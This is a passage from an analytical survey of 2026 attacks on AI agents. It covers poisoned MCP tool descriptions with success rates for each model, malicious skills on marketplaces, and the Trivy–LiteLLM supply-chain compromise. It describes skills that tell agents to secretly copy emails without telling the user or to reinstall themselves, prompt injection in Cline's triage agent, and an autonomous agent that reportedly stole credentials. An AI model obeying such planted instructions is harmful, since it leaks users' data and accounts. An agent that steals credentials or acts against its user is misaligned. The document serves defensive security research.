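Nine of the 12 frameworks, including the baseline, had average attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None deliberately checked the content of tool descriptions, and the three outliers differed because of other design choices. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios where the malicious server reused an honest tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model had asked for it. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, at 34.4%.

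One poisoned description works about equally well, on average, against agents built with nine different sets of software, so an attacker who wants many victims doesn't have to study each one's setup. In Herley's terms, that makes the attack scalable. However, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine.

The differences between models were much larger:

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid tests | Success rate |
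|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The newest Anthropic models were misled at low rates, so better models aren't always easier to mislead. Newer models aren't always safer either, since Mistral Large 3 did much worse than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection in 4 of its 10 failures but carried it out anyway.

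These rates also depend heavily on the test. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, but the two studies used different attacks and counted success differently. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models completed the same tasks without an attack, so a model's low rate could be partly due to it being bad at using tools. They also acknowledge that their scenarios came from published techniques, which some models may have seen in training.

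A second run of the whole experiment gave the same result in 93.5% of the combinations. A description that misleads a model once will therefore usually mislead it again, even if the average success rate across the 45 scenarios is low.

The researchers also built a simple scanner that checks descriptions as the harness loads them. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, so they regard it as only a partial control.

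### What the 40.55% figure measures

Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of remote tool servers as evidence that their scenario is realistic: *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers, and confirmed 7,973 by starting an MCP connection with each. Of those, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a password, key or login.

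Missing authentication is a real weakness, but it is a different danger from a server that misleads agents. Authentication lets a server check who is calling it, but does not show the caller that the server is trustworthy. Whether a server requires a login therefore does not show whether its tool descriptions are true. Zhou and colleagues assume that the servers are not compromised and study what an outsider could do to them.

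Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database that had gone online without authentication by mistake, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records.

The percentage covers public servers that the two search engines could find, regardless of how many people used them. It excludes servers on users' own machines and private company networks. The set of public servers also changes quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a smaller series of scans from July 2026, in which 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run were missing from the next, three days later.

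### Who is supposed to check a server

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing, and the organisations declined to class any of them as vulnerabilities. By their account, the maintainers of the protocol's software kit said protection against later changes should come from "host-side review of tool calls", which leaves the job to the harness. LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft, whose AutoGen framework was the subject of one report, said its documentation already describes tool servers as trusted. Deepset, the maker of Haystack, expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service, but promised to explain the risk better in its documentation.

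The vendors' argument is reasonable when the server is a package running on the user's own machine, because its code can steal files without misleading the model, much as postmark-mcp stole emails. The argument is weaker for a remote server, whose code runs elsewhere. A poisoned description may then be the attacker's only way to reach the user's files and other accounts, and a framework that passes the description on unchecked gives the attacker that access.

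The protocol's specification also leaves much of the protection to the harness and the user. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the harness show the inputs before sending them. A confirmation dialog gives little protection if it omits the inputs, as Cursor's did in April 2025.

The protocol's official registry mainly checks publishers' identity. According to the protocol's documentation, a server's name must match a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls. This would prevent a stranger from publishing a server there under Postmark's domain, but not from publishing a malicious one under their own. The registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the catalogues that reuse its listings, but a remote server may have no package for npm to scan. The registry removes malware, but under its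 moderation policy, users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". One of the people behind the registry told Socket, a security company, that countermeasures against tool poisoning would have to wait for later versions.

Docker reports that it ties each server it builds for its catalogue to a particular version of the source code and has AI agents review incoming changes. This helps users who choose servers from such a catalogue, but an agent can also acquire a server through an installed skill. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found that 93.10% of their dependencies on potentially vulnerable tool servers came only through other components, so someone reading just the main skill would not see them.

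## 2026: malicious skills in public marketplaces

In 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to public marketplaces. A skill is a set of instructions for an agent to follow, so one harmful step among twenty useful ones stands out less than an instruction hidden in a tool description, which is only supposed to describe the tool. Security teams reported that between 0.1% and 17% of skills were malicious, and much of that range comes from differences in what they sampled and how they counted.

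### How a skill differs from a software package

A malicious skill can do harm through its written instructions alone, whereas a malicious package needs code. At the start of a session, the agent usually loads only the name and a short description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match a skill, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them with the user's permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can therefore act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

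An attacker can also split an attack between a skill's instructions and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint-editing skill whose instructions require a backup. The backup script sends the finished presentation to an outside server. The attack would be hard to notice from either part alone, because the instructions describe a sensible precaution and the script looks like an ordinary upload. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found what seems to be the same skill, compared it with the genuine one, and saw that the attacker had added three lines to a file of 484.

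Most attackers rely on a skill's written instructions. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful features in 157 malicious skills. The instruction files held 84.2% of them and the scripts only 8.5%, though many of the instructions told the agent to fetch and run code from elsewhere. One skill rerouted everything the agent sent to its model through the attacker's server. Another told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every email and not to mention it. A person would be suspicious of that instruction, but an agent may follow it. Liu and colleagues argue that producing such a skill is closer to writing a phishing email than an exploit.

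### ClawHub in February 2026

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. Koi (2026) describes publishing there as permissive. A single account was able to publish 354 malicious skills, and dozens of listings had the same name apart from a few random characters at the end. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, shows that the number of new skills published on ClawHub each day rose from a small number in mid-January to several hundred by early February.

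Several researchers noticed malicious skills at about the same time. On 1 February, Levi found nine from one actor, with about 6,880 downloads in total. Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent, and a human researcher validated every finding. Koi classed 341 skills as malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation that told users to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, login keys, chat logs, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version recorded keystrokes. Of the skills Koi listed, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. OpenSourceMalware, which reported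 on part of the campaign, notes that it relied on deception and needed no technical exploit. Koi's report gives no figure for losses.

ClawHavoc therefore mostly used skills as a new place to advertise existing malware. Some of the other six skills made more use of the agent. One posed as a weather tool, read the settings file where the agent keeps its access keys, and sent the contents to an outside address. Two others contained otherwise working code that also gave the attacker remote control of the machine, so normal use of the skill started the attack.

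By 16 February ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, later put the number at 1,184. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills in a copy of the marketplace made on 20 April. Two accounts had published 552 of these (88%), and a third had published 20.

ClawHub's early removals took down individual skills but didn't stop the attackers from trying again. In *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, Snyk describes a malicious skill that posed as ClawHub's installation tool. The marketplace removed it on 3 February, but a renamed copy was still available and had nearly 100 installs. The account that published the original is the one with 20 malicious skills in the April data. If that data contains only skills that were still public, as Zhao and colleagues say, the account was still offering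 malware 11 weeks after Snyk exposed it.

In response, OpenClaw arranged for the malware-checking service VirusTotal to scan ClawHub, and the registry skills.sh added scanners from three companies, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). When Zhao and colleagues checked again on 15 July, everything from the two largest malicious accounts was gone. Only 23 of the 627 skills still had an identifiable record, and each was labelled "malicious" or "suspicious".

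### Comparing the counts

Other teams looked beyond ClawHub. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two sites that index skills stored on the code-sharing service GitHub. They searched for suspicious patterns and ran each of the 4,287 matches for up to a minute on an isolated system stocked with fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. One actor was behind 85 (54.1%) of the malicious skills. Each impersonated a different brand, but all 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would stay private.

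*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) screened 134,934 skills. It selected the passages that received the most attention from a small language model, and a larger model judged whether they were malicious. The antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed about 900,000 skills for its half-yearly threat report, published in July.

| Count | Date of data | Sample | Method | What counted as malicious | Result |
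|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 skills on skills.rest and SkillsMP | Pattern search, test runs, two reviewers | Harmful behaviour that appeared deliberate | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi | About 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Audit with an agent, validated by a researcher | Delivering malware, giving remote control or stealing credentials | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | 3,984 skills, all or nearly all from ClawHub | Automated scan, then manual confirmation | Installing malware or backdoors, or stealing data | 76 (1.9%) |
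| Koi, update | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Continued scanning | As in Koi's first count | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 66,157 skills on ClawHub | Program analysis, test runs, manual review | Reviewers' judgement of the combined evidence | 627 (0.95%) |
| ESET | March to May | About 900,000 skills from popular repositories | ESET's own analysis | ESET's own classification | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |
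| Etteib and colleagues | 2026, published in June | 134,934 skills on LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh | AI screening, two reviewers | Harm to the user or the agent, excluding general hacking tools | 131 (0.10%) |

The highest early figure, 17%, comes from the security company Bitdefender. According to Unit 42, the figure describes the skills Bitdefender analysed in OpenClaw's first few weeks.

### Why the rates differ so much

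Bulk uploading explains most of the difference between the rates of malicious skills in three of the studies, and a high rate mostly means that someone had recently uploaded many malicious skills. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, the rate in Koi's first count falls from 11.9% to 0.24%, or only 6 of the remaining 2,522 skills, too few for a precise percentage. Without the two largest accounts, the rate that Zhao and colleagues found falls from 0.95% to 0.11%. Without the actor who impersonated brands, the rate in the January study falls from 0.16% to 0.07%. These subtractions reduce the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from about 75 to about three.

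The percentage of listings that are malicious is a poor guide to the risk of installing any particular skill. Hundreds of near-identical malicious listings can raise the percentage sharply even if hardly anyone installs them, while a single malicious skill among the most popular barely changes it.

The number of accounts may also overstate the number of attackers. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills (19 skills in total) that appeared to come from independent authors but connected to the same servers.

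Within days of Koi's count of 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, Snyk's team confirmed 76. Bulk uploading doesn't explain the gap, because Snyk counted republished copies separately instead of removing duplicates. The largest group it describes from one source had just over 40 skills, far fewer than ClawHavoc. The team says its figure is an undercount because it worked from a scraped copy of the site, which may have missed many of the ClawHavoc skills. The two companies may also have used different criteria for calling a skill malicious.

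The count also depends on the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it behaved suspiciously during a one-minute test, and they call their result a lower bound. They rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and report that 93.2% contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the test, while a further 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If every dormant trigger were hostile, the January total would be about 4,000 rather than 157, and the rate would be about 4%. That is probably far too high, because they don't establish that the dormant code would do harm. They also describe most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious on review as benign tools. Still, the rate is much less certain than the figure of 0.16% suggests.

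People who read the same skill often disagree about how to classify it. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as false alarms. The other 121, a third of the total, remained in dispute, so the count of malicious skills depends heavily on how a reader treats them. Their method focuses on written instructions rather than bundled code, and the version they deployed caught only 52% of planted attacks in a laboratory test.

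ESET's examples of malicious skills include some that use Mimikatz and Impacket. Attackers use these programs to steal passwords and move through networks, but professional testers also use them with permission. Etteib and colleagues might have classified some of these skills as offensive tools.

Some skills labelled malicious may not come from criminals. Etteib and colleagues classed 49 of their 131 skills as openly malicious, with words like "stealer" in the title, and suspect that people published them for testing. The altered PowerPoint skill may also be a test. Liu and colleagues list it as "Full Upload Injected PPTX", a name a criminal would probably not choose, and its upload address contains the name of SkillJect, a published research attack. Such skills could still harm anyone who installed them, but they are weak evidence of criminal activity.

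It is hard to tell whether the problem is getting worse. ESET found that the number of malicious skills increased fivefold between March and May, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ESET warns of AI abuse & quishing surge in attacks*. But the total number of skills was also growing fast. Jia and colleagues put the public total in June at 1.43 million, nine times as many as three months earlier. If both figures described the same collection of skills, the malicious share would have fallen. The fivefold increase therefore doesn't mean that the risk rose fivefold, but because the figures cover different collections, they can't show whether the malicious share rose or fell.

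### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Malicious skills do harm on purpose, unlike vulnerable skills, which have a weakness that somebody might exploit. An honest author can fix a vulnerable skill, but the registry has to remove a malicious one, and the user may need to replace every password the agent could reach.

Reports often confuse skills that have security issues with skills that are malicious. Snyk's study found at least one security issue in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it examined (36.8%) and a critical issue in 534 (13.4%), but confirmed only 76 as malicious. The headline of Snyk's own February blog post called the first group "1467 Malicious Payloads". *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, and Liu and colleagues report that it flagged 26.1% as potentially risky. That figure doesn't measure how many of the skills were written to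 cause harm.

Many of the flagged skills do something useful but dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills read outside content, such as web pages or social media posts, which could contain prompt injections. They also found that 8.7% had direct access to money, which is hard to avoid in a skill for paying bills.

A skill for the website Moltbook has a risky design but is not malicious. It runs every few hours and downloads a fresh copy of its instructions each time. Whoever controls the website could make every installed copy act against its user overnight, and a reviewer who had approved the skill the day before would have seen nothing wrong. The Snyk team presents this as a risk, not as an attack that took place.

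### Copied skills that turned malicious later

In July 2026 an attacker changed skills after people had started installing them. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the attacker copied the public code of an AI tool called Paperclip, including its skills, and published it under an almost identical name. The copies appeared on skills.sh, which the software company Vercel runs.

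The registry recorded the first installs on 5 July, when the skill files were still identical to the genuine ones. On 11 July the attacker altered a setup guide that the skills shared. An agent that followed it would download and run a program that searched the machine for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attacker. The skills were already trending on the registry that day and stayed popular through the month. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. By then the registry showed more than 1.7 million combined installs.

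The files were clean for only six days, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* attributes the attack's success to patience. On the day of the change, the trending list showed 46,600 installs for the group. If that was a normal day's total, the clean period would account for about 280,000 installs, or a sixth of the final figure. Most of the installs probably came after the skills had turned malicious. Many users may have installed them because of a familiar name, as happened with postmark-mcp.

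The same attacker also put malicious software on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Defenders identified one package in under two hours and another within an hour, but the altered skills were available for three weeks. PyPI has had many years to attract people who inspect new uploads, while skill registries are only beginning to do so.

On 6 August, Zenity (2026) announced a free scanning service and further findings, including dozens of malicious skills. Over 30% of the dangerous ones used Claude Code or OpenClaw to download and run malware. One was written to make the agent change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another had more than 250,000 installs and reached a registry's top 150 while going undetected for several months. Zenity sells security software for agents, so it has an interest in alarming findings, but it published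 enough detail about the Paperclip campaign for others to check.

### Why installs are not victims

Zenity Labs says that the 1.7 million total is not a number of people and that it doesn't know how many victims there were. Several of the skills had counts close to 300,000, which is what the registry would show if people installed the whole group together and it counted each skill separately. In that case, the total represents roughly 300,000 installations of the group, some of which would be repeat installs by the same person or by automated systems that set up a fresh machine for every job.

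An install also doesn't mean the attack ran. The harmful text was in the setup guide, which the main skills directed the agent to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. An agent that never had to do either might never have read the guide. For the theft to succeed, the machine also had to hold something worth stealing and allow the connection to the attacker's server.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that some malicious skills had significant download counts before they were removed, but warn that such counts can be manipulated. Attackers have a reason to inflate them, since a popular skill looks trustworthy and rises in the rankings. The 6,880 downloads in Levi's report may also be inflated.

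Install counts can also be too low, because people copy skills directly from GitHub or from a colleague, and the registry doesn't count those copies. Removing a listing doesn't delete them, or the copies already on users' machines. Zenity Labs advises anyone who ran the malicious program to treat both the agent and the computer as compromised.

### How one skill affects others

The Paperclip skills for planning and for managing agents contained no malicious command, but they directed the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which led to the altered setup guide. Someone who checked only the planning skill could have approved it without noticing the attack.

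References like these are fairly common. Jia and colleagues found that 8.92% of the 1.43 million skills they studied relied directly on another skill, while 15.48% relied directly on software packages and 22.25% on outside services. A skill can also depend on packages indirectly, through a long chain of other skills. One skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages, but those skills led to others, and together they brought in 1,754 packages.

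Reuse is also concentrated, with the 20 most reused skills receiving 14.12% of all links between skills. An attacker who altered one of them could affect every skill that relies on it, including those written by honest developers who might never learn of the change. The attacker would still have to gain control of the original or persuade people to use a copy, and the harmful text would reach only agents that followed the link.

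Skills rarely state what they depend on in a form that software can check. Only 1.40% had a field for dependencies, and about 20% gave a version number. Because 58.73% of skills shared a name with at least one other, usually with different contents, a user who follows a reference by name alone may get the wrong skill.

Known malicious skills had spread to few others through dependencies. Jia and colleagues traced the names in public threat reports to 194 skills, of which 26 (13.4%) were connected to a reported skill only through their dependencies. The 13.4% is a share of those 194 skills, which are about 1 in 7,400 of the skills in the study, though the paper's wording could suggest that 13.4% of all skills inherit a malicious component. Matches for general warning signs, such as commands that download and run code, were much more common, and 60% to 78% of the skills with these matches had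 them only through dependencies. The matches are only leads to investigate, because many legitimate skills contain the same commands.

The team manually confirmed that a public GitHub collection still contained copies of two malicious skills from the ClawHub campaigns, and that other skills there could lead an agent to them. Another skill that others in its collection depended on still referred to postmark-mcp, the malicious email server from 2025.

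## 2026: hijacked packages, editor extensions and self-spreading malware

An attacker who steals the right to publish a genuine component doesn't have to get strangers to install it, unlike the attacker who copied Paperclip's skills. The component's users already trust it, and many of their machines download new versions automatically. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP hijacked a popular security scanner in this way. The group then used credentials it had collected through the scanner to gain access to LiteLLM, a library that connects agents and other software to models from many companies.

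### What a stolen publishing right adds

Publishers usually identify themselves to a registry with a token, a long secret string that works like a password. Anyone who has the token can release the next version. A hijacked release has the package's genuine name, account and history, so it lacks the unfamiliar publisher and short history that a careful user might notice in a fake such as postmark-mcp.

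Proof of a package's origin may not help either. The npm registry can attach a signed record, called provenance, of the build system that produced a package, but this record doesn't show whether the maintainers meant to release the package. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a hijacked release that had valid provenance.

The hijacker does have less time, because the rightful owner can cancel a stolen token and many people watch a popular package. The altered Paperclip skills were available for three weeks, whereas most hijacked releases in the TeamPCP campaign lasted hours.

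### The scanner that read the passwords

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws. Many companies run it on their build systems, the servers that automatically test and publish their code. These servers often hold the credentials for releasing software and managing cloud accounts, which an attacker could steal by hijacking the scanner.

The first theft happened in late February. According to the security company SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the thief was an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw, not TeamPCP. It exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automation on GitHub and took a powerful access token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March, but its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the company missed some, which left an attacker with access.

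On 19 March, TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. It also changed two add-ons that run Trivy on GitHub. GitHub projects label each release with a tag, such as a version number, and whoever controls the project can move a tag to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of one add-on's 77 tags, and all seven of the other's, to malicious code. A company that had used the same version for years therefore received malicious code under the old number. The real scan still ran after the malware, so the results looked normal.

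| Component | Available (UTC) | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| setup-trivy add-on | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 | 4 hours |
| trivy-action add-on | 19 March, 17:43, to 20 March, 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, as container images | 22 March, 15:43, to 23 March, 01:40 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 to about 11:19 | About 40 minutes |

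The times in the first three rows come from Aqua Security, those for the container images (ready-to-run copies of the program) from SOCRadar, and those for LiteLLM from the project itself. Aqua Security reports that its team contained the attack at 20:38 on 19 March, but according to its own list of exposure times, one add-on was still delivering malicious code nine hours later. The attacker returned on 22 March, published the container images and made some of Aqua Security's private code public. The company found no sign that its commercial products were affected. These products use a separate copy of Trivy that receives changes later, after a security review.

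### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's build system also ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, identify three weaknesses that together let the attacker through. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a reviewed version, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it did not need.

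The attacker then uploaded two malicious versions straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). OSV's advisory, *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), gives the same sequence. The security company CloudSEK had instead reported that the poisoned build published the releases. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the difference, CloudSEK replied that its evidence concerned how the attacker got the credential, while the other accounts concerned how the attacker used it.

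The first version's malware ran when a program loaded one part of LiteLLM. The second version, published 13 minutes later, ran its malware whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing used LiteLLM. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and other secrets. Unit 42 found that they also took keys for paid access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Many of the people at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Installing an agent framework or tool server that depended on an unpinned version of it could also install the malicious release. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, its hosted service or the source code on GitHub were unaffected.

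SOCRadar estimates that 40 minutes of exposure led to hundreds of thousands of automated installs, because people download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day. At a steady rate, the figure would be lower:

$$3.4 \text{ million} \times \frac{40}{24 \times 60} \approx 94{,}000.$$

Even this figure is probably too high, since some of those downloads would have been of older, pinned versions. Still, it is more than 50 times the total downloads reported for postmark-mcp.

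The release was online for only 40 minutes, partly because of luck. FutureSearch, the company that first reported it to PyPI, describes the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). SOCRadar attributes the discovery to a bug in the malware, which started so many processes that computers ran out of memory. Engineers investigating the crashes traced them to LiteLLM. PyPI acted quickly once it received the report, but a less clumsy attack might have gone unreported for longer.

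### How many organisations lost something?

In August, CloudSEK published a dataset of potential exposure at more than 2,500 organisations. SOCRadar analysed 2,188 of the records individually, and says the numbers differ because not all the records had enough information to identify an organisation.

Of these 2,188 organisations, 2,085 (95%) appeared in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM releases came out. Most of the exposure therefore seems to come from the earlier Trivy stage, even though headlines named LiteLLM. But the dataset may understate LiteLLM's share, because CloudSEK identified organisations mainly from information in their build systems. Developers who installed LiteLLM on a laptop would be harder to match to an employer.

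CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the records came from files the attackers had captured, which it obtained through confidential sources. If the dataset is genuine, somebody took those files, but it is uncertain whether each file belongs to the organisation named, whether it contained a working credential, and whether anyone used that credential. SOCRadar gives the confidence rating as high for 56% of the records, medium for 39% and low for 6%. The entry for Volkswagen lists 2,242 runs of its build system and no secrets.

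CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) describes the other headline figure, 434,000, as the number of potentially exposed pipelines, the automated processes that build and release software. But the company told The Hacker News that the figure is a count of captured files and data thefts, and may include the same pipeline more than once.

Public reports of confirmed harm are much rarer. The best-documented victim is the European Commission, which received the compromised Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that an attacker used the compromised Trivy to obtain a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security team received its first alerts five days later. By then, the attacker had created another access key and explored the account.

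The attacker took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data related to the websites of up to 71 clients, 42 of them parts of the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. The extortion group ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March. CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had moved into the Commission's other cloud accounts, although the stolen key could have allowed it.

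The security company Checkmarx reported that attackers had used credentials stolen through Trivy to access its code and publish malicious releases under its name. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with expert workers, confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity.

The three named victims are certainly not the only ones, since companies have little reason to announce such losses. The FBI warns in *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a notice dated 2 July, that affiliated criminals are likely to use the stolen credentials long after the first break-in. SOCRadar saw a broker advertising more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign. The thieves Herley described struggled to turn stolen passwords into money, but a group that can sell stolen data or share it with extortionists does not have to exploit every victim itself.

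### How package malware spreads itself

The Trivy attackers had to decide what to do with the credentials they stole, whereas self-spreading malware, known as a worm, uses stolen credentials automatically. When a worm runs on a developer's computer or a build system, it looks for publishing tokens and releases infected versions of any packages those tokens can publish. When other maintainers install these versions, the process repeats.

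The growth of such an outbreak depends on how many new maintainers each infected one leads to:

$$R = m \times s,$$

where $m$ is the number of other maintainers who install an infected release before somebody removes it, and $s$ is the share of them whose publishing rights the malware can use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 maintainers install the release and the malware can publish from 1 in 10 of their machines. Then $R = 3$, and one infected maintainer leads to 3 others, then 9, then 27. If the registry removes each infected release in a sixth of the time, and installs arrive steadily, $R$ falls to 0.5. The outbreak then dies out after reaching, on average,

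$$\frac{1}{1-R} = 2$$

maintainers, including the first.

Real outbreaks are less regular, because one maintainer of a very popular package can infect far more people than a hundred others. But the calculation shows why quick removal helps more against a worm than against an ordinary malicious package. Removing a release protects the people who would have installed it and everybody they would have infected. Each new round requires almost nothing from the attacker, which makes a worm an extreme case of a scalable attack.

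The FBI lists three worms among TeamPCP's malware. It says two of them, Mini Shai-Hulud and a variant called Miasma, spread through registries such as npm and PyPI. The third, CanisterWorm, tries to infect the npm and PyPI packages that its victims manage, according to Expel's *More supply chain compromises*. Google dates the group's attacks on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, which distributes container images, from February to May 2026.

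The largest documented wave came on 11 May. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) lists more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, with 404 malicious versions in total. They included Guardrails AI, which developers use to check model outputs, and software for using the French company Mistral AI's models. There were fewer separate break-ins than packages, since about three-fifths of the packages belonged to two projects. TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, accounted for 42, and the automation company UiPath for 65.

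OpenAI was among those affected. According to The Hacker News' *TanStack*, the company disclosed that the attack reached two employees' devices but did not compromise user data or production systems.

Later attacks used similar malware. In October, an attacker released an infected version of Tensorlake's developer kit on npm, according to Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026). The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) adds that the malware could republish other packages. This ability is not evidence that it spread further.

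A hijacked package can do harm without spreading. Expel also describes malware in xinference, a popular program for running AI models, that collected credentials from the machines of people who installed the program.

### AI coding tools as the way in

AI tools have also helped attackers gain the initial access they needed to publish. The Trivy case began with an autonomous agent, if SOCRadar's account is correct. In another case that February, the attack exploited the victim's own AI agent.

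The project behind Cline, a coding agent, used an AI system to sort the problems users reported on GitHub. On 9 February, security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that a prompt injection in one of these reports could ultimately expose the project's publishing credentials. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm. According to Cline, the altered version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the release did little damage compared with what the attacker could have done with the same access. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

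Anyone on the internet could write to the agent that sorted reports, and the project had in effect placed that agent near its publishing credentials. Strictly limiting who could publish would not have helped much, because the attacker did not have to impersonate an authorized publisher.

### MemTensor: malware inside an agent's memory

In September, attackers hijacked two packages from MemTensor, whose open-source software MemOS gives agents long-term memory. One was a plugin that connects OpenClaw to the memory service, and the other was a Python package called MemoryOS (Zanki, 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*).

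Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin were malicious, but the two between them were clean. One version of MemoryOS, 2.0.34, was also malicious. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes malware that collected cloud, code and publishing credentials. PyPI had quarantined MemoryOS by 23 September, but the malicious versions of the plugin were still available on npm when the article came out.

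The plugin ran the malware when the agent's main service started and each time the agent searched its memory. With each search, it also passed the malware the text of the user's request, which can contain private information that password-stealing malware would not normally find on a disk. The reports show that the malware received this text, but not that it sent the text to the attacker.

The attacker altered the program that handles the memories rather than the memories themselves, so this was not memory poisoning. The stored notes could all have been accurate, and deleting them would have left the malware in place.

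SafeDep found that the attacker got the publishing tokens by submitting changes that made MemTensor's release system leak them. The malware could also insert itself into other npm and Python packages, but when the reports appeared nobody knew whether it had done so.

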